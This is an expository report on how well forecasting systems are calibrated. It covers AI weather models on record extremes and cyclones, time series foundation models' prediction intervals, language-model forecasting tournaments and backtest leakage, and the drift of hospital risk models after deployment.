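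That growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 of the 5,129 heat records in the sample were that extreme, and neighbouring cells may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from days without such a record. The physics-based ensemble assigned these events about eight times the probability justified by their frequency in ERA5, so a model could beat it just by raising fewer false alarms. On the records that did occur, three of the four AI ensembles had worse weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat came from days that did not break the record.

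The results for cold are more convincing. All four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble on the cold extremes that occurred two standard deviations beyond the record. WeatherNext 2's average penalty on those 203 cases was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble.

For wind, the gains were smaller and less reliable. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles improved the score at the record threshold by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble. At ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for wind records of that size were more than five times as high as they should have been, which is the opposite of the error a cap would produce.

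Rankings again depended on the reference. Three of the AI ensembles had trained only on ERA5. Against the HRES analysis, their CRPS for all temperatures two days ahead was 43–61% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, while WeatherNext 2's was 31% better after extra training on the HRES analysis. For heat records, the three mostly no longer had an advantage at the record threshold, where they did worse than the physics-based ensemble, but they still mostly did better further beyond it.

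### Tropical cyclones

Strong cyclones are a harder test than temperature, which is fairly smooth and can set a record in a grid cell without being dangerous. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* covers 178 strong cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025, and scores forecasts of their position and strength separately.

The study scores position by turning the storm centres in an ensemble's forecasts into a probability map and measuring how much of the probability lies near the storm's actual track. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, and GenCast did better on 78%. The differences were smaller in the earlier years, when GenCast did better on 68% of 106 storms and FourCastNet 3, a much newer model than the one in the removal experiment, did better on 58%.

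Forecasts of storm strength were worse than forecasts of position. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models' rank histograms for wind were U-shaped, which means the observed wind fell outside the ensemble too often, and it was more often above every member than below. These confident errors are dangerous because a forecast can put the storm in the right place but give a narrow range of winds that are all too low. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread at these lead times.

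The cause may be the training data. Unlike the data in the removal experiment, ERA5 contains strong cyclones, but it underestimates their winds. FGN and GenCast had extra training on the HRES analysis, which has stronger winds, but the range of storm strengths in their forecasts stayed closer to ERA5's. This suggests that the first round of training, with its weaker winds, still had an effect, although the study did not retrain the models to test this. Both models reproduced the link between strong winds and low pressure quite well, with a rank correlation of about −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis.

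The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* found the same split in other studies. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models predicted the track as well as an American physics-based model but, unlike that model, underestimated the storm's strength. The review concludes that physics-based models still have the advantage in forecasting record-breaking weather. It covers only journal articles, so this conclusion does not take the October replies into account.

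### Local records and unfamiliar weather

Good forecasts of record heat do not contradict the experiment in which FourCastNet, trained without strong tropical cyclones, could not forecast one, because the two tests involve different kinds of missing data. Weather that breaks a local record may resemble events from other places in the training data, as with Dubai's rainfall in 2024. London had never reached 40°C before 2022, but a global model has trained on many hotter days elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own results, and add that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

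Most records are also broken by small margins. In the 2022 sample, about two thirds of the heat records beat the old one by less than half a standard deviation. A model might only need to extend a familiar pattern slightly to forecast these.

The hindcasts more closely resemble the test in which networks trained without one ocean basin's major cyclones and could still forecast strong storms there, though less well. The networks failed severely only when the training data contained no major tropical cyclones from any basin. None of the hindcasts recreates that situation, so they can't refute the experiment.

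Forecast skill may depend on whether the training data contain similar weather patterns rather than similar values. The review describes an AI model, FuXi-S2S, that gave useful forecasts of cold spells in Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, further ahead than physics-based systems could. It did less well on a cold spell whose circulation had few counterparts in its training data.

Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they suggest removal experiments to find them. For heat, this would mean training one ensemble model without the world's most extreme heatwaves and another without an equal number of ordinary days, then comparing the probabilities they give to the heatwaves left out.

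## Benchmarks of general-purpose time series models

Weather forecasters can train a network on decades of global records. A shop with two years of sales has too little data for that, but it can use a time series foundation model. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model that learns from series in several domains and can then forecast a new series without retraining. Well-known examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

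These models nearly always work with incomplete data, usually the recent history of one series with no record of the promotions, roadworks or outbreaks that affected it. Their prediction intervals have to be wide enough to allow for everything the history leaves out.

### How the models produce quantiles

Most new general-purpose time series models, including Chronos-2, express uncertainty by outputting a fixed list of quantiles, according to *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on the model family of the same name.

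A network learns the quantile for probability $\tau$ by minimising the pinball loss, which for a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$ is

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y > q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y \le q.\end{cases}$$

A small increase in $q$ raises the loss by $1-\tau$ per unit when the outcome is below $q$ and lowers it by $\tau$ per unit when the outcome is above. These effects balance when a share $\tau$ of outcomes falls below $q$, so training favors calibration, at least on the training data.

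The models are trained to predict only the quantile levels that their developers chose. The model t0-alpha outputs five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and its software returns the 10% quantile when a user requests a lower one. Meyer and colleagues tested this on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks in areas such as energy, transport and sales. About 10.9% of outcomes fell below the supposed 1% quantile, and a nominal 98% interval would have covered 78% of outcomes. Extending the outer quantiles with an exponential curve reduced the share below the 1% quantile to 1.6% without retraining. The software for TiRex, another popular model, has the same fault.

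### Better calibrated than older methods

*Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five foundation models on six datasets covering product reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. It compared them with ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network, both fitted to each dataset. The main measure is the average gap, over the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, between each level and the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, and the worst possible score is 0.5.

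The foundation models scored close to 0.05 or better on every dataset except patents, and generally beat both older methods. They were also neither consistently overconfident nor consistently underconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because the foundation models train on a quantile loss, while image and text models train on losses that reward the right answer.

This is good evidence that the models are not inherently overconfident. But ARIMA and N-BEATS scored worse because their intervals were too wide, and someone mainly worried about confident errors might not count this underconfidence against them.

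There were also two exceptions. Every method was overconfident on patents, and the foundation models became overconfident in long forecasts that they had to build in stages, by adding their own forecasts to the history and running again. The simplest way is to add only the median forecast, but the next run then treats that forecast as an observation. Another way is to continue from each quantile separately. With 16 or 32 steps per run, this often produced intervals whose coverage was over 15 percentage points too low. Continuing from random sample paths worked better, as did forecasting more steps per run.

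### Errors that cancel

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. On the measure that Adler and colleagues used, its results for most models were similar to theirs (0.05 to 0.075). Chronos-T5 (0.10) and Sundial (0.15) were clearly worse, and Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. The two studies differ more on whether this measure is enough. It pools all forecasts, so opposite errors can cancel.

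Suppose a shop forecasts demand one day ahead and one week ahead, equally often, with 90% intervals. The one-day intervals cover 99% of outcomes and the one-week intervals cover 81%. Pooled coverage is 90%, but demand falls outside the one-week intervals 19% of the time, almost twice the intended 10%.

Computing coverage separately for each horizon (the number of steps ahead) reveals this error. If coverage were instead 81% when the model predicts high demand and 99% when it predicts low demand, each horizon would still have 90% coverage. Finding that error would require grouping forecasts by predicted value.

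The study proves that each of these checks finds at least as much error as the one before. Let $r_h$ be the coverage error at horizon $h$, with a sign, and $r_h(\hat q)$ the same error among forecasts whose predicted quantile is $\hat q$. Then

$$\Big|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |r_h| \;\le\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\big|r_h(\hat q)\big|,$$

because the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values. In the shop's case, the pooled error is 0 and the per-horizon error is 9 percentage points. The table gives the averages over the 14 models.

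| Error | Forecasts grouped by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | nothing | 0.069 |
| Per-horizon | horizon | 0.097 |
| Value-conditioned | horizon and predicted value | 0.131 |

Per-horizon error is 40% higher than pooled error. Value-conditioned error is higher still, but this further rise is less certain, because sorting forecasts into smaller groups creates apparent errors by chance, which account for roughly half of it. In the study's tests, 65% of the model-dataset pairs showed real value-dependent errors and 82% showed real differences between horizons, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone.

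On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the smallest Moirai model had a pooled error of only 0.008, but its coverage was off by as much as 38 percentage points at some times of day. On air pollution, the same model looked well calibrated overall, but when it predicted a pollution peak, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Chronos-T5 made the opposite error on traffic. When it predicted congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. In these and the study's other examples, the forecasts were too extreme in both directions.

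Pooled error understates the error at the worst horizon by more as forecasts get longer. On 21 configurations with several forecast lengths, the error at the worst horizon rose from 0.13 for short forecasts to 0.30 for long ones, while pooled error rose from 0.056 to 0.097.

### What one correction can repair

A user can recalibrate these models by relabelling their quantiles. On a dataset of daily Seattle traffic, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered only 77% of outcomes. Isotonic regression, fitted to the earliest forecasts, replaced them with the intervals between the model's 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles. These wider intervals covered 91% of the later outcomes.

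The study repeated this on 42 configurations, each time fitting one correction to the earliest 20% of forecast windows and testing it on the rest. The corrections removed 37% of the pooled error, but only 19% of the per-horizon error and 15% of the value-conditioned error. They removed more than half of the pooled error for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, whose errors were mostly in the same direction, and 9–24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

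After recalibration, the gap between pooled and per-horizon error grew by 24%, mainly because pooled error fell faster than per-horizon error. Good pooled coverage is therefore even weaker evidence of good coverage at each horizon than it was before. In 38% of the model-dataset pairs, per-horizon error did not improve, and for the smallest Moirai model on hourly Seattle traffic it rose from 0.105 to 0.117.

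One correction cannot fix errors of opposite sign because it moves every interval the same way. The table shows the shop's options, assuming its forecast errors follow bell curves.

| The 90% interval runs between the model's | Coverage, one day ahead | Coverage, one week ahead | Pooled coverage | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% quantiles (no change) | 99% | 81% | 90% | 9 |
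| 2% and 98% quantiles | 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 15% and 85% quantiles | 90% | 60% | 75% | 15 |

Isotonic regression would select the first row, because pooled coverage is already perfect. Widening the intervals fixes the one-week forecasts but makes the one-day forecasts even more underconfident. The study proves that no single relabelling can reduce per-horizon error below half the original gap between per-horizon and pooled error, here 4.5 points. A separate correction for each horizon would avoid this limit, but each would be fitted to fewer outcomes.

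In the study, the correction removed 37% of pooled error when fitted to the earliest windows and 67% when fitted to randomly chosen ones. The random windows came from the same period as the test, so the difference probably reflects how much the series had changed over time. Forecasters have only past outcomes to fit the correction to, so they should expect a reduction closer to 37%.

### Coverage under particular conditions

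Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, looked for hidden errors in forecasts of motorway traffic, which the six datasets of Adler and colleagues did not include. They tested three models on data from congestion-prone sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. In free-flowing traffic, the models' 90% prediction intervals contained close to 90% of the actual values. During transitions between free flow and congestion, the intervals for an hour ahead contained only 55–80%, depending on the model and region.

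They attribute this to the shape of the forecasts. Before a possible jam, the speed an hour later will probably be either about 65 or about 15 miles per hour, but the models give a single range centred between the two. Widening intervals after misses raised coverage by at most 3 percentage points. Mixing in speeds that each sensor had recorded after similar readings raised coverage to 71–84%, but made the intervals 50–80% wider.

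The forecaster's dilemma probably also explains part of the shortfall, because Wang and colleagues sorted the periods by the speeds that actually occurred. If a jam has a 4% chance of forming, a perfect 90% interval can leave it out, and coverage on days with a jam would then be zero. This objection doesn't apply to the finding about Chronos-T5 and congestion, which comes from grouping forecasts by what the model predicted.

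*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) tracked the coverage of 80% intervals from Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on daily bike rentals, over runs of 100 consecutive forecasts. Coverage rose and fell with the seasons and sometimes dropped below 60%. If misses were independent, chance would typically move coverage over 100 forecasts by only about 4 percentage points.

### Test series that the models may have trained on

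Developers and benchmark designers use the same public archives, so a test series may also be in a model's training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that TimesFM's developers appear to have trained it on an hourly traffic dataset that they also used to evaluate it. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count in which only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 general-purpose models were absent from every model's training data.

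It is less clear how much pretraining contamination improves forecasts. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared rain gauges whose records are in Chronos's training files with nearby gauges whose records are not. After adjusting for how hard each gauge's rain was to forecast, they estimated the included gauges' advantage at no more than 5–6% of Chronos's logarithmic score. In a separate experiment, they added copies of some series to the training data of six models. Five models needed 8 to 80 exposures to a copy before they forecast it measurably better, and the sixth, a Moirai model, showed no effect after 320.

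This comparison is reassuring only about rain gauges and Chronos, and Yang and colleagues do not claim more. Both groups of gauges recorded the same storms, so the comparison does not measure any benefit from training on the same weather. It also measures accuracy rather than coverage. A model that had memorised a series could give narrow intervals that nearly always contained the true value, so it would look both sharp and well calibrated.

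*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing only on data from after a model's training cutoff. This rules out overlap between the training and test data, but comparing the new score with an older one does not show how much overlap had helped, because one period may be easier to forecast than the other. In Yang and colleagues' data, rain from mid-2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rain from 2010 to 2014, by about twice the difference they were trying to measure.

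### Structural breaks and missing inputs

Average coverage is also a poor measure of how models handle sudden, lasting changes, because few forecasts in a benchmark fall just after one. If 2% of forecasts did, and none of their intervals contained the outcome, a model with 90% coverage on the rest would still have 88.2% coverage overall. *Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* (2026), a position paper, proposes instead counting the new data points a model needs after such a change before its error returns to normal.

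Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, on artificial series that it could not have trained on. In one kind of series, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. The tests covered nine kinds of series and four history lengths, and the model's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in each test. Every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one test, though the largest of these failures came from series with only two seasonal cycles, not from breaks. These figures measure the accuracy of single-number forecasts, so they do not show whether the model's prediction intervals were wide enough after the jump.

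The design of these models helps to explain why a jump in level need not hurt them much. Many rescale each history by its own mean and standard deviation, forecast, and then reverse the scaling. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that such a forecaster $f$ satisfies

$$f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b \quad \text{for } a > 0.$$

If traffic halves, the forecast halves too, provided that the history already shows the lower level. In seven of nine shifts in traffic data, Chronos-2 and TimesFM were at least as accurate as before. But in one dataset, their error was up to 29% higher at weekends than on weekdays, although the readings differed less than in that dataset's other shifts. This may be partly because the models received just over five days of history, which on a Saturday includes almost no weekend traffic.

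Telling a model when the change happened can also improve its forecasts. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave pretrained models this information without retraining them, which improved forecasts of infectious disease and of financial volatility around US central bank announcements.

All of this concerns changes that happened before the forecast was made. Ebrahim and colleagues left out breaks after the end of the history because no method can forecast them from the history alone. The only protection against such breaks is a forecast interval already wide enough to cover the values that follow.

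Gaps in the history are a milder problem. Meyer and colleagues deleted random points from the histories of 12 GIFT-Eval tasks and measured the increase in CRPS. With half the points missing, it rose by 31% for t0-alpha, 32% for TiRex and 18% for Chronos-2. With three quarters missing, it rose by 56%, 50% and 27%. On a dataset of COVID-19 deaths, t0-alpha's score became 6.5 times worse. Since CRPS combines accuracy with calibration, these figures don't show whether the prediction intervals widened enough to match the larger errors.

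*When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) comes closest to testing for confident error. It gave five models inputs from related series and made those inputs unreliable either throughout or only in the forecast period, after a clean history. At every level of degradation, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and t0 produced narrower intervals with lower coverage when the history was clean. Unlike a degraded history, a clean one contained no evidence that the inputs deserved little weight.

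## Live tournaments of language models forecasting world events

A time series model needs a history of numbers, and many events have none. Language models can use text to forecast such events, for example whether a company will go public this year. But they need a search engine or documents in the prompt to get news from after their training cutoff, the date at which their training data end.

### Why backtests leak

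The cleanest test of a forecasting model uses questions whose outcomes are not yet known, so no training document or search result can contain the answers. But researchers must wait weeks or months for the outcomes, and by then newer models have appeared. Many therefore run backtests, or hindcasts, in which models forecast world events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the outcomes can leak into these tests.

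The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 collect questions from 2021 whose answers are already known, including whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025, and a model that recognises the backtest can deduce "no". Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another.

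Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. Their date filters let through pages updated later, and later events influence which old pages rank highly. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, a connection that became prominent only after the events of January 6, 2021.

Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but gave the correct date when the prompt listed its cutoff as that November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

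When outcomes leak into a backtest, a model's confidence looks more justified than it is. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 answers and would get 75 right in live use. If the backtest reveals 20 of the outcomes, the model gets about 80 right, and its measured overconfidence falls from 15 percentage points to 10.

### How accurate the models are

ForecastBench, a live benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and templates generate the rest from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In one-sided tests of equal accuracy,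 the top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. The institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had projected parity slightly later, in late 2026. At the time of that post, the best model trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081.

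The human baseline is weak because superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute extrapolates statistically from those forecasts and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving systems against a fixed baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection seems right.

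Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had scored worse than that price. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, so their parity on these questions may only mean that neither added much information to the market price.

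The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots, programs that combine language models with search, with professional forecasters whose forecasts the bots cannot see. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. This compares the two teams' logarithmic scores, so confident errors are expensive. If the professionals give an event 95% and the bots give it 90%, the bots lose 5 points when it happens and gain 69 when it doesn't.

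Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals led the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If every question had been yes-or-no, the bots would have given the actual outcomes about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, which would mean 18% less probability by the same calculation. The summer 2026 lead was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, so either side could still have a real advantage. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

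A leaderboard can also reward overconfidence. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who assigns every answer a probability of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who treats a particular winner as certain has an equal chance of scoring 0 or 1. The average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but this forecaster has a 50% chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that the top system among many may have gambled and been lucky, though they say it is unclear whether current systems forecast this way.

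### How well calibrated they are

De Neufville, who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, thinks the bots perform close to the level of top humans but are "sometimes too confident in their reasoning" (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Published calibration results broadly support the claim of overconfidence, at least for single models that give high probabilities without search.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, without search, on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs. When a model was more than 90% confident in an answer, it was wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. A well-calibrated model would have been wrong less than 10% of the time. This was a backtest, but if any outcomes had leaked into the training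 data, they would probably have made the models look better.

Nel's further claim that extended reasoning makes calibration worse is doubtful. The evidence is an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 was prompted for the probability of "yes" but almost never gave a number below 50%. It still got 65% of the questions right, whereas always answering "yes" would have got 40%. Its numbers were therefore probably its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, and the ECE appears to count a confident, correct "no" as a large error. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 28% of the answers to which it gave more than 90%, which puts it in the middle of the five models.

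*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that one small model, EF-8B, was nearly calibrated on held-out questions when it stated probabilities below 0.5, but overconfident above that. Answers with a stated probability of 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and those with 0.93 were right 70% of the time. A probe, a small model that estimates the probability from the network's internal activity, had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The paper concludes that the model distorts its confidence when putting it into words. But the probe ranked the answers by likelihood no better than the stated probabilities did, so ordinary recalibration might have reduced the error about as much.

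Results are better on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that gives every model the same news and current market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* covers 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Five representative models had ECEs between 0.041 and 0.067, while the market prices had an ECE of 0.069, so copying the prices can't fully explain the models' calibration. OpenAI's o3, the best calibrated of the 23 models tested, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Weaker models had ECEs of up to 0.2. Sport made up 76% of the events, but the main patterns held when other subjects had more weight. ECE doesn't measure the direction of errors, so these figures don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

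*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the probabilities that seven model versions gave to a home win, a draw and an away win 24 hours before each football match. The averages broadly matched how often the outcomes occurred, with deviations in several ranges but no consistent bias in either direction. Averaging may have hidden overconfidence in individual models. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. These ratings were informative, as the favoured outcome occurred in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest.

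### What search and averaging change

Search improves accuracy, but the evidence that it improves calibration is weaker. On 100 Prophet Arena events, models had the best Brier scores with both news and market prices, and the worst with neither. Comparing Prophet Arena with Nel's test suggests that search improves calibration too, but the two also differ in their models, questions and scoring. In the football forecasts, calibration had no consistent bias, whatever information the models could use.

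A model with search can still lack the latest news. On Prophet Arena, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market long before an event resolved. The market overtook them as the outcome approached because its prices reflected breaking news sooner.

*LEAP* (2026) compares asking a model for the whole forecast at once with eliciting separate likelihoods and combining them. When asked for the whole forecast at once, models put too much probability on one option. The difference in overconfidence between the two methods grew from 13.3 to 23.3 percentage points as the forecasts reached further ahead.

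Most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Capping reduces the penalty for confident errors. Under the logarithmic score, lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 97% worsens the score by 0.03 when the event happens and improves it by 3.4 when it doesn't, so capping improves the average score if more than about 0.9% of such forecasts are wrong.

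Averaging helps when forecasts differ by chance, but it can cause underconfidence. Suppose an event has even odds, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. If both clues point to "yes", each forecaster gives 0.8 and so does their average, but the correct probability is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94. This underconfidence matters less for repeated runs of one model on the same search results, since those runs have no independent clues to combine.

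*AIA Forecaster* (2025) combines several forecasts and recalibrates them. It matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It trailed the market consensus on a harder set of questions, but averaging the two beat the consensus alone. Adding weak forecasters makes a combined forecast less accurate. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the ten best bots.

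As with ensembles, averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. AI has since solved one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of a shared error, but Alexander writes that such forecasts have underestimated AI progress every year.

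### Consistency checks

Outcomes take months to arrive, but some errors are detectable at once, because a model's probabilities for related questions cannot all be right. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening by June and a 60% chance of happening by December. Anything that happens by June has also happened by December, so

$$P(\text{by December}) = P(\text{by June}) + P(\text{July to December}),$$

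and the model's answers would make the last term −10%.

A trader could exploit this by buying two contracts at the model's prices. One costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the event happens by December, and the other costs 0.30 and pays 1 if it does not happen by June. Together they cost 0.90 and always pay at least 1. The table also compares the squared errors of the model's two forecasts with those of a forecaster who gives 65% for both questions.

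| When the event happens | Trader receives | Squared errors at 70% and 60% | Squared errors at 65% and 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | 1 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| July to December | 2 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not by December | 1 | 0.850 | 0.845 |

The revised pair scores better whatever the outcome, so the original forecasts could have been improved without knowing what would happen. But the check doesn't show which of the original forecasts was wrong, since the right answers might be 70% and 80%, or 50% and 60%.

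*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a trader's guaranteed profit as a general measure of inconsistency. If a model gives probability $a$ to an event and $1-b$ to its opposite, then $a$ and $b$ should be equal, and with a logarithmic score the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right).$$

Probabilities of 0.70 for the event and 0.50 for its opposite add up to 1.20 and give a profit of 0.04. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.21 also add up to 1.20 but give a profit of 0.14, so the same discrepancy counts for more when one of the forecasts is nearly certain.

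The simplest checks no longer distinguish models very well. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that most models correctly handle mutually exclusive outcomes and nested questions like the June and December ones. Alexander reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if a given party wins, than on ordinary ones.

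A consistent forecaster can still be badly overconfident. For example, a forecaster who treats an election result as certain can pass every consistency check by making every other forecast fit that assumption. A model without search that gave the Bank of Korea an 83% chance of holding its rate and a 17% chance of changing it would also pass, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. Consistency checks, like some other checks that don't require known outcomes, only compare a model's forecasts with each other, so they cannot detect evidence missing from all of them.

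## Records of forecasting systems in use

A forecasting system in daily use has to work with whatever data its organisation produces, and people act on its forecasts. In a forecasting tournament, researchers choose the questions and the forecasts rarely affect what happens. Hospital risk models are well documented because hospital records contain both each patient's predicted risk and what later happened. Researchers can therefore measure calibration on hundreds of thousands of real forecasts.

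### Four hospital systems after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. All four had passed a validation test on past data. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds during the study, so any change in performance came from the conditions they ran in.

The table gives the AUROC, which measures discrimination, and the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predicted probabilities are too extreme. Each cell lists the values at validation, during the first six months of use, and afterward.

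| System | What it forecasts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Intercept after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | −0.36 |
| B | Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 6–12 hours | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | −0.41 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.17 |
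| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | −0.19 |

In System A's first six months, the AUROC fell by 0.01, which could be chance, so someone monitoring only discrimination would have noticed nothing wrong. But the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, which is hard to explain by chance.

If the slope of 0.71 and the intercept of −0.36 come from the same regression, a stated risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk $q$ given by

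$$\operatorname{logit}(q) = -0.36 + 0.71 \times \operatorname{logit}(0.8) = -0.36 + 0.71 \times 1.386 = 0.62,$$

which makes $q$ about 65%. The same calculation gives 74% for the first six months. In the later period a stated 95% would correspond to 85%, and a stated 50% to 41%. Below about 22% the error changes direction, so that a stated 5% corresponds to 8%. Only about 9% of System A's forecasts preceded a transfer to intensive care, so most stated risks were probably in this lower range, where the system understated the danger.

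Kopanitsa does not state whether the two numbers come from one regression. If the intercept instead comes from a fit with the slope fixed at 1, System A's risks were too high on average and, for a plausible spread of risks, a stated 80% would correspond to an actual risk nearer 55%. Either way, its highest forecasts were overconfident.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than discrimination. This describes Systems A and B well, but not System D. System D's AUROC had dropped by 0.03 after six months and by 0.07 at the end, while its calibration slope stayed closer to 1 than any other system's.

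The decline also began early. When Kopanitsa counted only the first three months of use, the average slope was already 0.08 lower than at validation. Part of this drop may come from the switch to live data rather than from drift. Past records are often more complete than a live data feed, so a model can lose information on the day it goes into use. But the slopes kept falling after that, which a single drop at launch can't explain.

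### Missing and late inputs

To find out what had changed along with calibration, Kopanitsa related each system's slope to two groups of indicators, one describing the patients and the other describing the data that reached the model. The table gives standardised coefficients, so their sizes can be compared. A more negative coefficient means a closer link with a falling slope.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
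|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs missing when the model ran | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Delay before data arrived | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
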